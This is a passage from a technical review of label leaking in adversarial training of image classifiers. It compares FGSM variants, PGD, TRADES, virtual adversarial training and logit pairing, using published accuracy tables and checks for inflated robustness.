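Experiments suggest that the example still holds despite most of these complications. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) computed single-step perturbations for CIFAR-10 images on a deep network, ResNet-18, then trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone. When the ResNet was trained at a low learning rate, the linear classifier perfectly fitted the perturbations from every stage of that training. It also did well on the perturbations of test images, whereas a linear classifier does badly on the images themselves.

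At a learning rate of 0.1, the perturbations were no longer perfectly separated, but they were still easier to classify than the images, and a two-layer network still fitted them completely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network makes smaller errors on its training images, so the gradient contains less information about the labels.

They also proved a version of the result for two-layer networks with random weights. Each picture activates roughly half of the hidden units, so the gradients for different pictures share a large component. The label sets the sign of that component, and one fixed direction separates the two classes with probability approaching 1 as the number of inputs and hidden units grows. The proof uses the raw gradient. Taking its sign, as FGSM does, breaks the proof's assumptions, so the evidence for FGSM itself is experimental.

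One of Zhang and colleagues' findings doesn't fit the 2016 explanation well. Kurakin and colleagues found that leaking vanishes under iterative attacks, and they presumed that iterative perturbations are too varied for a network to recognise. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Mądry and colleagues also saw leaking in FGSM training but not in PGD training. Yet when Zhang and colleagues separated PGD perturbations by label, the number of attack steps (5, 10 or 100) made little difference. Perturbations from a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network were *easier* to separate than those from an ordinary network. The label information is evidently still there, at least when the perturbation is viewed without the image. A likelier reason it doesn't help is the one from the two-class example, that an iterative attack recomputes the gradient and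 so avoids the changes the network has learned to exploit.

### What an attack without the label can reveal

Suppose that an attack computes the altered image x′ from the original x alone, perhaps with some random numbers. Any classifier that does well on x′ can then be turned into an equally good classifier for x, by running the attack first and classifying the result. So the best possible accuracy on altered images can't exceed the best possible accuracy on clean ones. This is a case of the data-processing inequality from information theory,

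I(y; x′) ≤ I(y; x)

where I(y; x) is the amount of information that x carries about y. If the attack uses the true label, the inequality no longer has to hold, because x′ then depends on y directly as well as through the picture.

In the two-class example, using the true label in the attack raises accuracy from 84% to nearly 100%. If the attack uses the classifier's prediction instead, the pattern contains information only about that prediction, so accuracy under attack stays at exactly 84%.

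The inequality limits the best possible classifier, and a trained network always falls somewhat short of that. An attack that doesn't use the true label might therefore happen to make images easier for a particular network to classify. The network's accuracy under such an attack could then exceed its accuracy on clean images. This would be unusual, and label leaking couldn't be the cause.

### Gradients that reverse along the way

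Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, reported what looks like label leaking in a network whose training perturbations used no true labels. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the 2016 recipe and the least-likely-class step. The network's accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at a budget of 16. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training.

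However, the FGSM attack in the test did use the true label. Under the least-likely-class step at the same budget, the network was 90.7% accurate, which is below its clean accuracy and consistent with the information argument. Surprisingly, a network can benefit from the label information in FGSM images without having trained on any such images.

The label may leak through the training images. Networks usually fit CIFAR-10's training set very closely, so a network's own ranking of the classes nearly determines the true label of a training image. A perturbation computed from that ranking would track the true label almost as well as FGSM does. ImageNet networks fit their training data less closely, and the effect was weaker there. Kurakin and colleagues' network trained with the least-likely-class step reached 76.2% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 8, compared with 76.3% on clean images.

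Na and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on the shape of the loss. They measured the correlation between the gradient at the clean image, which FGSM uses, and the gradient at the attacked image, averaged over 128 test images. In 20-layer networks with adversarial training, the correlation fell quickly as the perturbation grew and was slightly negative at sizes between 1 and 3. They argued that where the correlation is negative, going further in the original direction reduces the loss, so a larger perturbation does less harm.

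It helps to write this out. Let v be the FGSM direction and g(t) the gradient after moving a distance t along it. The change in loss at budget ε is then

L(x + εv) − L(x) = the integral of v · g(t) from t = 0 to t = ε

At the start, v · g is the sum of the absolute gradients, so the loss must rise. If the later gradients become uncorrelated with v, the loss levels off. It ends up below its clean value only if it then falls by more than it rose, which requires the correlation to reverse strongly or for a long stretch. Na and colleagues measured a slight reversal on average, and the correlation varied widely between images.

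Their account explains why accuracy can rise with the size of the perturbation, whether or not the attack uses the label. As the budget grew from 2 to 16, their network's accuracy rose from 88.3% to 90.7% under the least-likely-class step and from 86.0% to 95.2% under FGSM. But their account doesn't explain why only FGSM took accuracy above its level on clean images, whereas label information does.

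The two accounts are compatible, and both hold in the two-class example. The loss rises until S gets near the threshold and then falls, because from that point the classifier responds to the pattern. This fall is the reversal, and leaking explains why the result favours the correct class. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the same combination in networks that had lost their robustness during FGSM training. A small step fooled these networks, while a full step made them predict whichever label the attack used, even a wrong one chosen at random. A reversed gradient alone would not explain why they followed an arbitrary label.

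Na and colleagues also removed both symptoms by adding perturbations computed on other, ordinarily trained networks to the training data. Accuracy under FGSM then fell as the budget grew, as it should, from 84.1% at a budget of 2 to 72.9% at 16. The perturbations no longer all came from the network's own gradient, so its classifications could not depend on that pattern.

### Detecting leaking in a test

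The quickest check for label leaking is to divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues noted that a successful attack should never give a ratio above 1. Their FGSM-trained network had a ratio of 1.16 at a budget of 8, while the network trained and tested with the least-likely-class step had a ratio of 0.95. A ratio above 1 is good evidence of a defective attack, but a ratio below 1 does not rule out label leaking, since the MNIST classifier leaked labels with a ratio of about 0.83.

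It also helps to test several budgets and see whether accuracy ever rises as the budget grows. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under the worst possible attack can only fall or stay the same. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) defines label leaking by such a rise, but this definition is too broad. The ordinarily trained Inception v3 was 27.2% accurate under the least-likely-class step at a budget of 8 and 29.5% at 16, although the attack did not use the true label and the model had no adversarial training. A single long step can overshoot the most harmful point. A rise means that the attack missed a more harmful change, and the cause may be leaking, overshooting or gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer point to harmful changes that still exist.

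The most informative check is to repeat the test with a label-free attack, and *ATAC* (2025) shows how much this can change the result. ATAC is a defence for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text descriptions. It compares CLIP's internal features for a picture with those for flipped and rotated copies. If the differences all point the same way, ATAC treats the picture as attacked and moves its features in the direction that should undo the attack.

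On six datasets, ATAC averaged 58.1% accuracy on clean images and 81.4% under ten-step PGD at a budget of 4. Its developers suspected that PGD relied too heavily on the true label, so they tried two attacks that don't use it. The first pushes the image's features as far as possible from their original position, and the second aims for a chosen wrong class. ATAC's average accuracy fell to 37.5% under the first and 35.4% under the second, and both attacks brought it below its clean accuracy on every dataset. Undefended CLIP scored 10.0% and 0.2% under these attacks, compared with 0.03% under ordinary PGD. Without label leaking, it is hard to explain why the new attacks are weaker than PGD against undefended CLIP but much stronger against ATAC.

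Stopping ordinary PGD as soon as it fooled CLIP left less label information in the picture. Average accuracy fell to 54.1%, but on DTD, a collection of textures, accuracy was still higher on attacked images (49.7%) than on clean ones (38.5%), so using the label less doesn't always prevent label leaking.

The strongest evidence comes from their test with a budget of 127.5 levels, where accuracy rose to 88.7%. A change of that size can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, after which no classifier can do better than always giving the same answer. High accuracy at this budget therefore can't be robustness, so testing at this budget is a simple extra check for any defence.

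Iterative attacks had seemed safe from label leaking in 2016, but ATAC leaked labels under PGD because the attack was computed on CLIP without the correction. None of the attack's gradients included the part of the system that exploited the pattern. When the attack accounted for the correction, ATAC's accuracy on another set of six datasets fell from 76.7% to 7.2%, so passing a label-free test doesn't establish robustness either.

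The problem is still common in this line of work. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) examined two other defences that correct CLIP's features, AOM and Defend-CLIP. CLIP's clean accuracy on the paper's 12 datasets was 66.5%. With a strong correction, accuracy under PGD peaked at 85.3%, at the largest budget in that test, 16 levels. The attack and correction together fixed about two-thirds of the originally misclassified images there, while the correction alone fixed almost none. At Defend-CLIP's published settings the inflation was smaller, 4.5 points at a budget of 4 levels and 0.5 points at 16, and could easily be mistaken for progress.

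Malik and colleagues recommend attacking only the images that the undefended model classifies correctly and leaving the rest unaltered. This removes the false corrections, but not every leaked label. In the invented test set above, the ten images that the network classifies correctly when clean and under FGSM, but misclassifies under the label-free attack, would still count as correct. Accuracy on the attacked images also couldn't exceed their clean accuracy, which would hide the easiest sign of leaking to spot. It is safer to run the label-free attack as well, on the same images and at the same budget.

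## Choosing which label the attack uses

Label leaking arises because the FGSM formula uses the correct label, y, so the obvious remedy is to compute the attack without it. Kurakin and colleagues compared seven single-step attacks as training methods, with two kinds of random noise as controls, and chose the least-likely-class step for their final ImageNet networks. Later experiments on smaller datasets suggest that changing the label solves less of the problem than their results implied.

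### The formulas

In the table, L(x, t) is the loss when t is treated as the correct class, and g is short for ∇ₓL(x, y), the gradient computed with the true label y.

| Variant | Altered image x′ |
|---|---|
| FGSM, true label y | x + ε · sign(g) |
| FGSM, predicted label ŷ (the most probable class) | x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, ŷ)) |
| Maximum entropy ("fast entropy") | x + ε · sign(∇ₓH(x)) |
| Least-likely-class step | x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), t = the least probable class |
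| Random-class step | x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), t = a class drawn at random |
| Gradient scaled by its length ("fast grad. L₂") | x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂ |
| Gradient scaled by its largest entry ("fast grad. L∞") | x + ε · g / ‖g‖∞ |
| Random signs | x + ε · sign(N), N = normal noise |
| Truncated normal noise | x + T, T = normal noise with standard deviation ε/2, cut off at ±ε |

H(x) is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is largest when the network gives every class the same probability. The paper describes this attack only in words, and the formula is the natural reading of that description. The two target-class steps have a minus sign because they reduce the loss for a wrong class, while the others raise the loss for the correct or predicted class.

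To see how the label changes the attack, write zⱼ for the network's score for class j and pⱼ for the probability it computes from the scores. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

∇ₓL(x, t) = Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ − ∇z_t

Every attack based on the sign of a loss or entropy gradient therefore pushes some class scores up and others down, and the label determines how hard it pushes each one. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for ship. Scaled so that the push on the cat score is −1, the attacks weight the three score gradients as follows:

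| Attack | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or predicted label | −1 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Maximum entropy | −1 | +0.71 | +0.29 |
| Least-likely class (ship) | −1 | −0.09 | +1.09 |
| Random class, if it draws dog | −1 | +1.02 | −0.02 |

When the network correctly labels a picture "cat", all of these attacks make that label less likely, and they differ mainly in which label they push the network towards. FGSM tends to push it towards the second most likely class, whereas the least-likely-class step targets the class the network considers least likely. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, the true-label and predicted-label attacks push in nearly opposite directions. The true-label attack makes the mistake worse, while the predicted-label attack tends to correct it.

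The scaled-gradient versions keep the relative sizes of the pixel gradients, which FGSM discards. In the earlier three-pixel example, the score for "3" was 5, and FGSM with a budget of 8 lowered it to −3. Scaling by the largest entry moves only the most sensitive pixel by the full 8 levels, and the score falls to −1.08. Scaling by length limits the whole change to a length of 8. The score then falls only to 0.07, and the classifier still labels the image "3". The difference between FGSM and scaling by length is far greater on real images. Inception v3 takes color images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. A change with a total length of 16 has a root mean square of only 16/√268,203 ≈ 0.03 levels per value, compared with 16 for FGSM.

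### Training with each variant

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with each method for 90,000 updates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Test attack | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | FGSM | 76.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| FGSM, true label | FGSM | 74.9 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| FGSM, predicted label | FGSM | 76.4 | 43.2 | 42.0 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
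| Maximum entropy | FGSM | 76.4 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Random-class step | FGSM | 76.4 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| Least-likely-class step | FGSM | 76.3 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
| Gradient scaled by length | Least-likely-class step | 76.8 | 44.0 | 33.2 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
| Gradient scaled by largest entry | Least-likely-class step | 75.6 | 52.2 | 39.7 | 30.9 | 25.0 |
| Random signs | FGSM | 76.5 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 32.7 |
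| Truncated normal noise | FGSM | 76.6 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 34.4 | 31.8 |

The true-label row has the highest robust accuracies, but they are the least believable. At a budget of 8, accuracy under attack is 85.3%, higher than the clean accuracy of 74.9%, which indicates label leaking. Most of the other rows also come from FGSM tests, which use the true label even though the same paper advises against testing with it, so the figures for the two target-class steps may also be somewhat too high.

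The scaled-gradient rows were measured under a different test attack, so the top row is the wrong baseline for them. In a longer run, an ordinary network was 31.5% accurate under the least-likely-class step at a budget of 2 levels and 27.8% at 8. By comparison, both scaled versions helped at 2 levels, but the gain was almost or entirely gone at 8. If the experiment used the length-scaled formula as printed, its training images were nearly identical to the clean ones, which would also explain why clean accuracy didn't fall.

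With 50,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/50,000)

or about ±0.37 points at 76.4%. Two accuracies of this size need to differ by roughly half a point before the choice of test images stops being a likely explanation. By that standard, the random-class and least-likely-class steps are tied at every budget, and neither has a clear clean-accuracy cost compared with ordinary training. The 1.9-point cost of true-label FGSM is real. Noise training gave no protection and even left accuracy under FGSM 2 to 5 points below that of the ordinary network.

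These intervals account for the choice of test images but not for random variation between training runs. The paper gives three results for what appear to be the same settings, with the least-likely-class step used on half of each batch. Robust accuracy at a budget of 8 was 74.5%, 75.5% and 76.1%, while clean accuracy varied less, at 77.5% or 77.6% each time. The runs may have differed in length, but a gap of one or two points in robust accuracy is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

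The large gaps are still meaningful despite this caution. Both target-class steps beat maximum entropy by more than 16 points at a budget of 8, so Kurakin and colleagues recommended them for training.

### The predicted label in training and in testing

Kurakin and colleagues recommended using the predicted label instead of the true one for testing. But a network trained with the predicted label was only 40.9% accurate at a budget of 8, three points better than a network with no adversarial training. They didn't explain this result, which conflicts with their general observation that training with any one single-step method protects against all of them.

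A mismatch between the training and test attacks can't be the explanation. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so both attacks produce the same altered image. This network classified 76.4% of the clean test images correctly and 40.9% of the attacked ones. So for at least 35.5% of the test images, it classified the original correctly but misclassified a version altered in the same way as its training images.

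By the same reasoning, the two training methods differed only on training images that the network was misclassifying at the time. On those images, the predicted-label attack often moves the picture towards its correct class, which makes the task easier. That could weaken training early on, when mistakes are common, but the effect seems too small to remove nearly all the benefit. An implementation error is also possible. Without a second experiment, the result is a reason to avoid the predicted label in single-step training, but its cause is not well understood.

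The predicted label also has a weakness as a test. The FGSM-trained network from the longer run was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 8. It misclassified 11.3% of the attacked images, so it classified at least 76.6 − 11.3 = 65.3% of all images correctly both before and after the attack. The predicted-label attack makes the same changes to those images, so the network would be at least 65.3% accurate under that attack too. Using the predicted label would stop accuracy under attack from suspiciously exceeding clean accuracy, but the network would still look robust.

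Testing such a network with the least likely class or a random class is more informative because these attacks change the pixels in a different direction even when the prediction is correct. However, neither attack is strong on every dataset, and an attack that works well for training may not work well for testing.

### The final ImageNet networks

For the main result, Kurakin and colleagues used the least-likely-class step for both training and testing. They also trained a deeper network with two extra Inception blocks. Accuracy is again in percent.

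| Network and training | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Deeper network, ordinary | 78.7 | 33.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Deeper network, adversarial | 78.1 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 74.4 |

Adversarial training lowered the standard network's clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Against single-step attacks with a budget of 8, it raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5% and top-5 accuracy from 55.1% to 92.0%. These gains are much too large to be chance, but they apply only to single-step attacks. Under an iterative version of the same attack, the standard network's accuracy was 3.0%.

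The deeper network lost 0.2 points less clean accuracy than the original, but this is weak evidence that size helps, because the difference is well within the sampling error. It is more useful to compare the deeper network with adversarial training, at 78.1%, to the original network with ordinary training, at 78.4%. The extra depth recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

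### The case for keeping the true label

In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu argue that training needs the strongest available attack and that true-label FGSM is stronger than the two target-class steps. They saved a network after every pass through the training data, computed attacks on each saved version, and used them against the finished network. For a large network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, FGSM lowered accuracy more than the other two over a wide range of perturbation sizes. This held whether the network was trained normally or with any of the three attacks. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and they used FGSM in all their later experiments.

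In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) report CIFAR-10 results in which the least-likely-class step was a weaker attack than FGSM. One of their adversarially trained networks was 75.5% accurate under the least-likely-class step and 55.8% under FGSM. They suggest that a small change can rarely turn a picture into something from a very different class. On ImageNet, the least-likely-class step seems to be the stronger attack, since ordinary networks in the 2016 experiments were less accurate under it than under FGSM.

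An attack that does the most damage to a finished network may still be a poor one to train on, because the network can adapt to its pattern. Wang and Zhang tested this by training CIFAR-10 networks on attacks that stepped away from the true label, towards the least-likely class, or towards the "most confusing" class, meaning the most probable class other than the true one. The budget was 8 levels. The first three results columns are for networks trained without random noise before the step, and the last is for networks trained with it.

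| Label used in training | Clean | FGSM | Seven steps | Seven steps, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 55.2 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Least-likely class | 92.6 | 97.9 | 0.0 | 34.1 |
| Most confusing class | 86.4 | 70.7 | 37.6 | 46.8 |

Without noise, training on the true label reduced clean accuracy to 55.2%, and the apparent robustness disappeared under seven attack steps. Training with the least-likely-class step preserved clean accuracy, but the model failed the seven-step test just as completely. Its 97.9% accuracy under FGSM was again higher than its clean accuracy. Avoiding the true label in training was therefore not enough to prevent label leaking in the FGSM test or to produce real robustness.

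The results with noise give some support to using a strong attack, since training with the true label gave 12.3 points more accuracy under a seven-step attack than training with the least-likely class. Targeting the most confusing class did as well as using the true label with noise, and much better without it. However, this method still needs the true label to decide which class to exclude. It also didn't solve the problem at larger budgets. On ImageNet at a budget of 16, Wang and Zhang found severe label leaking and gradient masking with a single step, and switched to two steps.

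The results in *Gray-box Adversarial Training* don't show that FGSM is sufficient by itself either. With ordinary FGSM training, the worst accuracy over all the saved attackers was 44.04% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8. The paper's method, which mixes in perturbations from earlier versions of the network, raised this to 65.43%. At a budget of 16 the figure was 67.41%, and the paper defines label leaking as accuracy that rises with the budget. All the tests used single-step attacks, so they don't establish whether either network would resist a stronger one.

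The evidence favours the true label only when something, such as random noise added before the step, prevents the network from exploiting the pattern in the perturbation. For small datasets, the most confusing class looks like the better target. On ImageNet, the two target-class steps are the best-supported options from the 2016 comparison, although no equally broad comparison has tested them under iterative attacks.

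### Attacks that use the whole prediction

An attack can also try to change the network's full set of predicted probabilities instead of using a single label. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced this idea before anyone had described label leaking, with the aim of training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), a fuller account, gives the same reason and does not use label leaking in its argument.

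Their perturbation is the change r that maximises

KL( p(· given x) ‖ p(· given x + r) ), with the length of r at most ε

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two sets are equal, which is its minimum, so its gradient at the clean image is also zero. A plain FGSM step would therefore not move at all. Miyato and colleagues get around this as follows:

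1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance ξ along d and compute the gradient of the divergence there.
3. Rescale that gradient to length ε and add it to the original image.

Near the clean image, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives, so the gradient in step 2 is about ξHd. Multiplying by H turns a random direction towards the one in which the predictions change fastest, and repeating the multiplication brings it closer. In practice, one round was enough. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The method was meant mainly to improve accuracy on clean data. On MNIST, it reduced error from 1.11% to 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for adversarial training that used the true label and the same kind of limit.

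Kurakin and colleagues suggested this approach for testing, as an alternative to using the predicted label. With a single step, the attack needs to move the image slightly first, because the gradient at the original image is zero. Otherwise the attack leaves the image unchanged, and the measured robust accuracy is the clean accuracy.

TRADES, a widely used training method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, applies a similar attack to robustness. It starts from the identity

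robust error = clean error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within the budget of a place where its answer changes. Reducing the clean error requires the true label. For the boundary error, it is enough to keep the prediction from changing, so the training loss becomes

L(x, y) + β · [ the maximum over δ of KL( p(· given x) ‖ p(· given x + δ) ) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

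A larger β puts more weight on robustness. To escape the zero gradient, the attack first adds noise with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a pixel level, then takes ordinary PGD steps. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8 levels, β = 1 gave 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD-20, and β = 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Zhang and colleagues base their choice to leave out the label on the theory of the trade-off. They cite the 2016 ImageNet paper but don't give leaking as a reason. Of the researchers behind these later methods, only Wang and Zhang cite leaking as a motive, and their method still uses the true label.

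These training results don't show what would happen with a single FGSM-style step in place of the ten PGD steps. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a different training loss for large datasets, argues that when there are many classes, the improbable ones dominate the sum in the divergence and make it most sensitive to classes that hardly matter. That would be a bigger problem with ImageNet's thousand classes than with CIFAR-10's ten. TRADES is still a common point of comparison, and *SORA* ran it in 2026 with the same ten steps and β = 6.

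The practical advantage of leaving out the label has been that training can also use unlabelled images. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones from CIFAR-10 and raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points. This was more than 95% of the improvement they got from adding the same number of labelled images.

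## Choosing one gradient step or several

The attacks that Kurakin and colleagues compared for training each compute a single gradient. A network trained on these attacks had almost no robustness to attacks that compute ten or twenty gradients. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, but the extra computation brought no benefit. Within a year, Mądry and colleagues had made multi-step training work on smaller images.

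### The iterative attacks of 2016

The basic iterative method repeats FGSM with steps of one pixel level:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)) )

Clip keeps each pixel value within the budget of its original value and between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255.

The iterative least-likely-class method chooses its target t once, from the network's prediction on the clean image, and steps towards it:

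xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, t)) )

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the version that targets the least probable class because the basic method often produced uninteresting mistakes on ImageNet, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The least probable class usually has little in common with the true one, so a successful attack might make the model label a dog as an aeroplane.

For both methods, the number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. A pixel needs at least ε steps to change by the full ε. The rule allows a few more for pixels whose gradient changes sign along the way, while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

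### Single-step training under iterative attack

Kurakin and colleagues ran both attacks on an Inception v3 trained with the least-likely-class step and on one trained normally. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Training | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative least-likely class | Single-step | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
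| Iterative least-likely class | Ordinary | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Basic iterative | Single-step | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

At a budget of 8, adversarial training raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack from 1.8% to 3.0%, compared with a gain of 47 points under the single-step version. The 1.2-point gain is too large to be sampling error on 50,000 images, but it has no practical value. The gain under the iterative attack was largest at a budget of 2, probably because one gradient is still fairly accurate over such a short distance.

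Under the basic iterative attack, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget. But this attack seems to have been weak, since quadrupling the budget from 4 to 16 barely lowered accuracy. Top-5 accuracy at a budget of 8 was only about 4 or 5 points above top-1 accuracy, so the attack usually either pushed the correct class far down the ranking or left it in first place. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.2% accuracy with ten-step PGD at a budget of 2. Their network and attack settings were different, but the gap is so wide that the last two rows are better evidence that adversarial training didn't help than that it did harm.

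Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative examples transferred to other networks less often than FGSM examples did, which they considered somewhat reassuring. The weakness to iterative examples therefore matters most when an attacker has access to the network's own gradients.

### Why leaking stops with several steps

Kurakin and colleagues presumed that label leaking disappears under iterative attacks because the perturbations are harder to predict. After ten one-level steps with a budget of 8, a pixel can be anywhere from 8 levels below its original value to 8 above, depending on how the gradient changed between steps.

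Mądry and colleagues' experiments support this. They ran PGD from many random points around the same image and found many separate maxima of the loss. These were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, and some of the perturbations even pointed in a direction opposed to the gradient at the original image. A network that had learned to infer labels from FGSM perturbations would infer the wrong labels from these, because FGSM always follows the sign of that gradient. However, part of the variety comes from the random starting points, whereas the 2016 attacks always started from the clean image.

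An iterative attack can also turn back before it starts to help the classifier. In the earlier two-class example, the sum S starts at about +20 for a picture of class +1, and the classifier reverses its usual answer when S is below −150. Each one-level step lowers S by about 39, taking it to −19, −58, −98 and −137. Near that point the loss stops rising and the attack turns back, so S stays around the values where the classifier is wrong. FGSM takes S straight to −280, where the reversed answer is correct. Moving the threshold closer to zero wouldn't help the classifier, because the iterative attack would turn back sooner.

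### Training on PGD

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative perturbations, which may be harder for networks to exploit than single-step ones. On ImageNet, this took a lot of computation, gave no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

Mądry and colleagues succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by combining a large network with a strong attack and training on the attacked images alone. For CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8 and a random starting point. To check how well PGD solves the inner maximisation, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images per dataset. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks based only on gradients would not find changes that were much more harmful.

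The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The wide network has layers ten times as wide as the narrow one.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | Narrow | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

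Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is the usual sign of label leaking. Neither classified any images correctly under PGD. With PGD training, accuracy fell as expected when the attack got stronger.

PGD training lowered the narrow network's clean accuracy by 13.3 points and the wide one's by 7.9, so Kurakin and colleagues were right to suspect that size matters. On MNIST, the smallest networks trained with PGD gave the same answer for every digit. On CIFAR-10, the wide network also fitted its adversarial training images much better, with an average loss of 0.022 compared with 1.11 for the narrow one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 98% and 33% for the correct class. Since the wide network fitted its adversarial training images almost perfectly, its low robust accuracy on test images is mostly a failure to generalise.

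MNIST was much easier. With a budget of 76.5 levels, the PGD-trained network was 98.8% accurate on clean digits and 89.3% accurate under the strongest PGD attack in the paper, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which removes many small changes from images that are nearly all black or white but isn't an option for photographs.

Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train against when the allowed perturbation is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar adversarial images.

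### Iterative training on ImageNet

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried PGD training on ImageNet again, using Inception v3 on 53 GPUs for about six days. They noted that the failed 2016 attempt had used no random start, but adding one made little difference. Under the worst of several targeted attacks, with budgets up to 16 and at most ten steps, accuracy was 0.7% with ordinary training, 1.5% with the 2016 single-step method and 3.9% with PGD.

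They then added a penalty for giving different class scores, or logits, to an image and its attacked version:

adversarial training loss + λ · average of D( z(x), z(x′) )

Here z is the list of logits, D measures the distance between two such lists, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that both pictures show a cat, and the penalty adds a signal that they show the same cat. Accuracy under attack rose to 27.9%, and accuracy on clean images was 72%.

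Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps in the original evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. A targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 16 reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Logit pairing had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps, but changes within the budget could still fool the model.

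This result is less conclusive than it seems. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged it but said their published figures came from different models that they hadn't released. In addition, the model that Engstrom and colleagues attacked was trained to classify only clean images, and adversarial images were used only in the penalty. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend combining the penalty with PGD training.

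Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested that combination on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, using targeted attacks with a budget of 16. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released logit-pairing model | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
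| Half the images attacked | 46.3 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Half attacked, with logit pairing | 45.2 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 13.5 |
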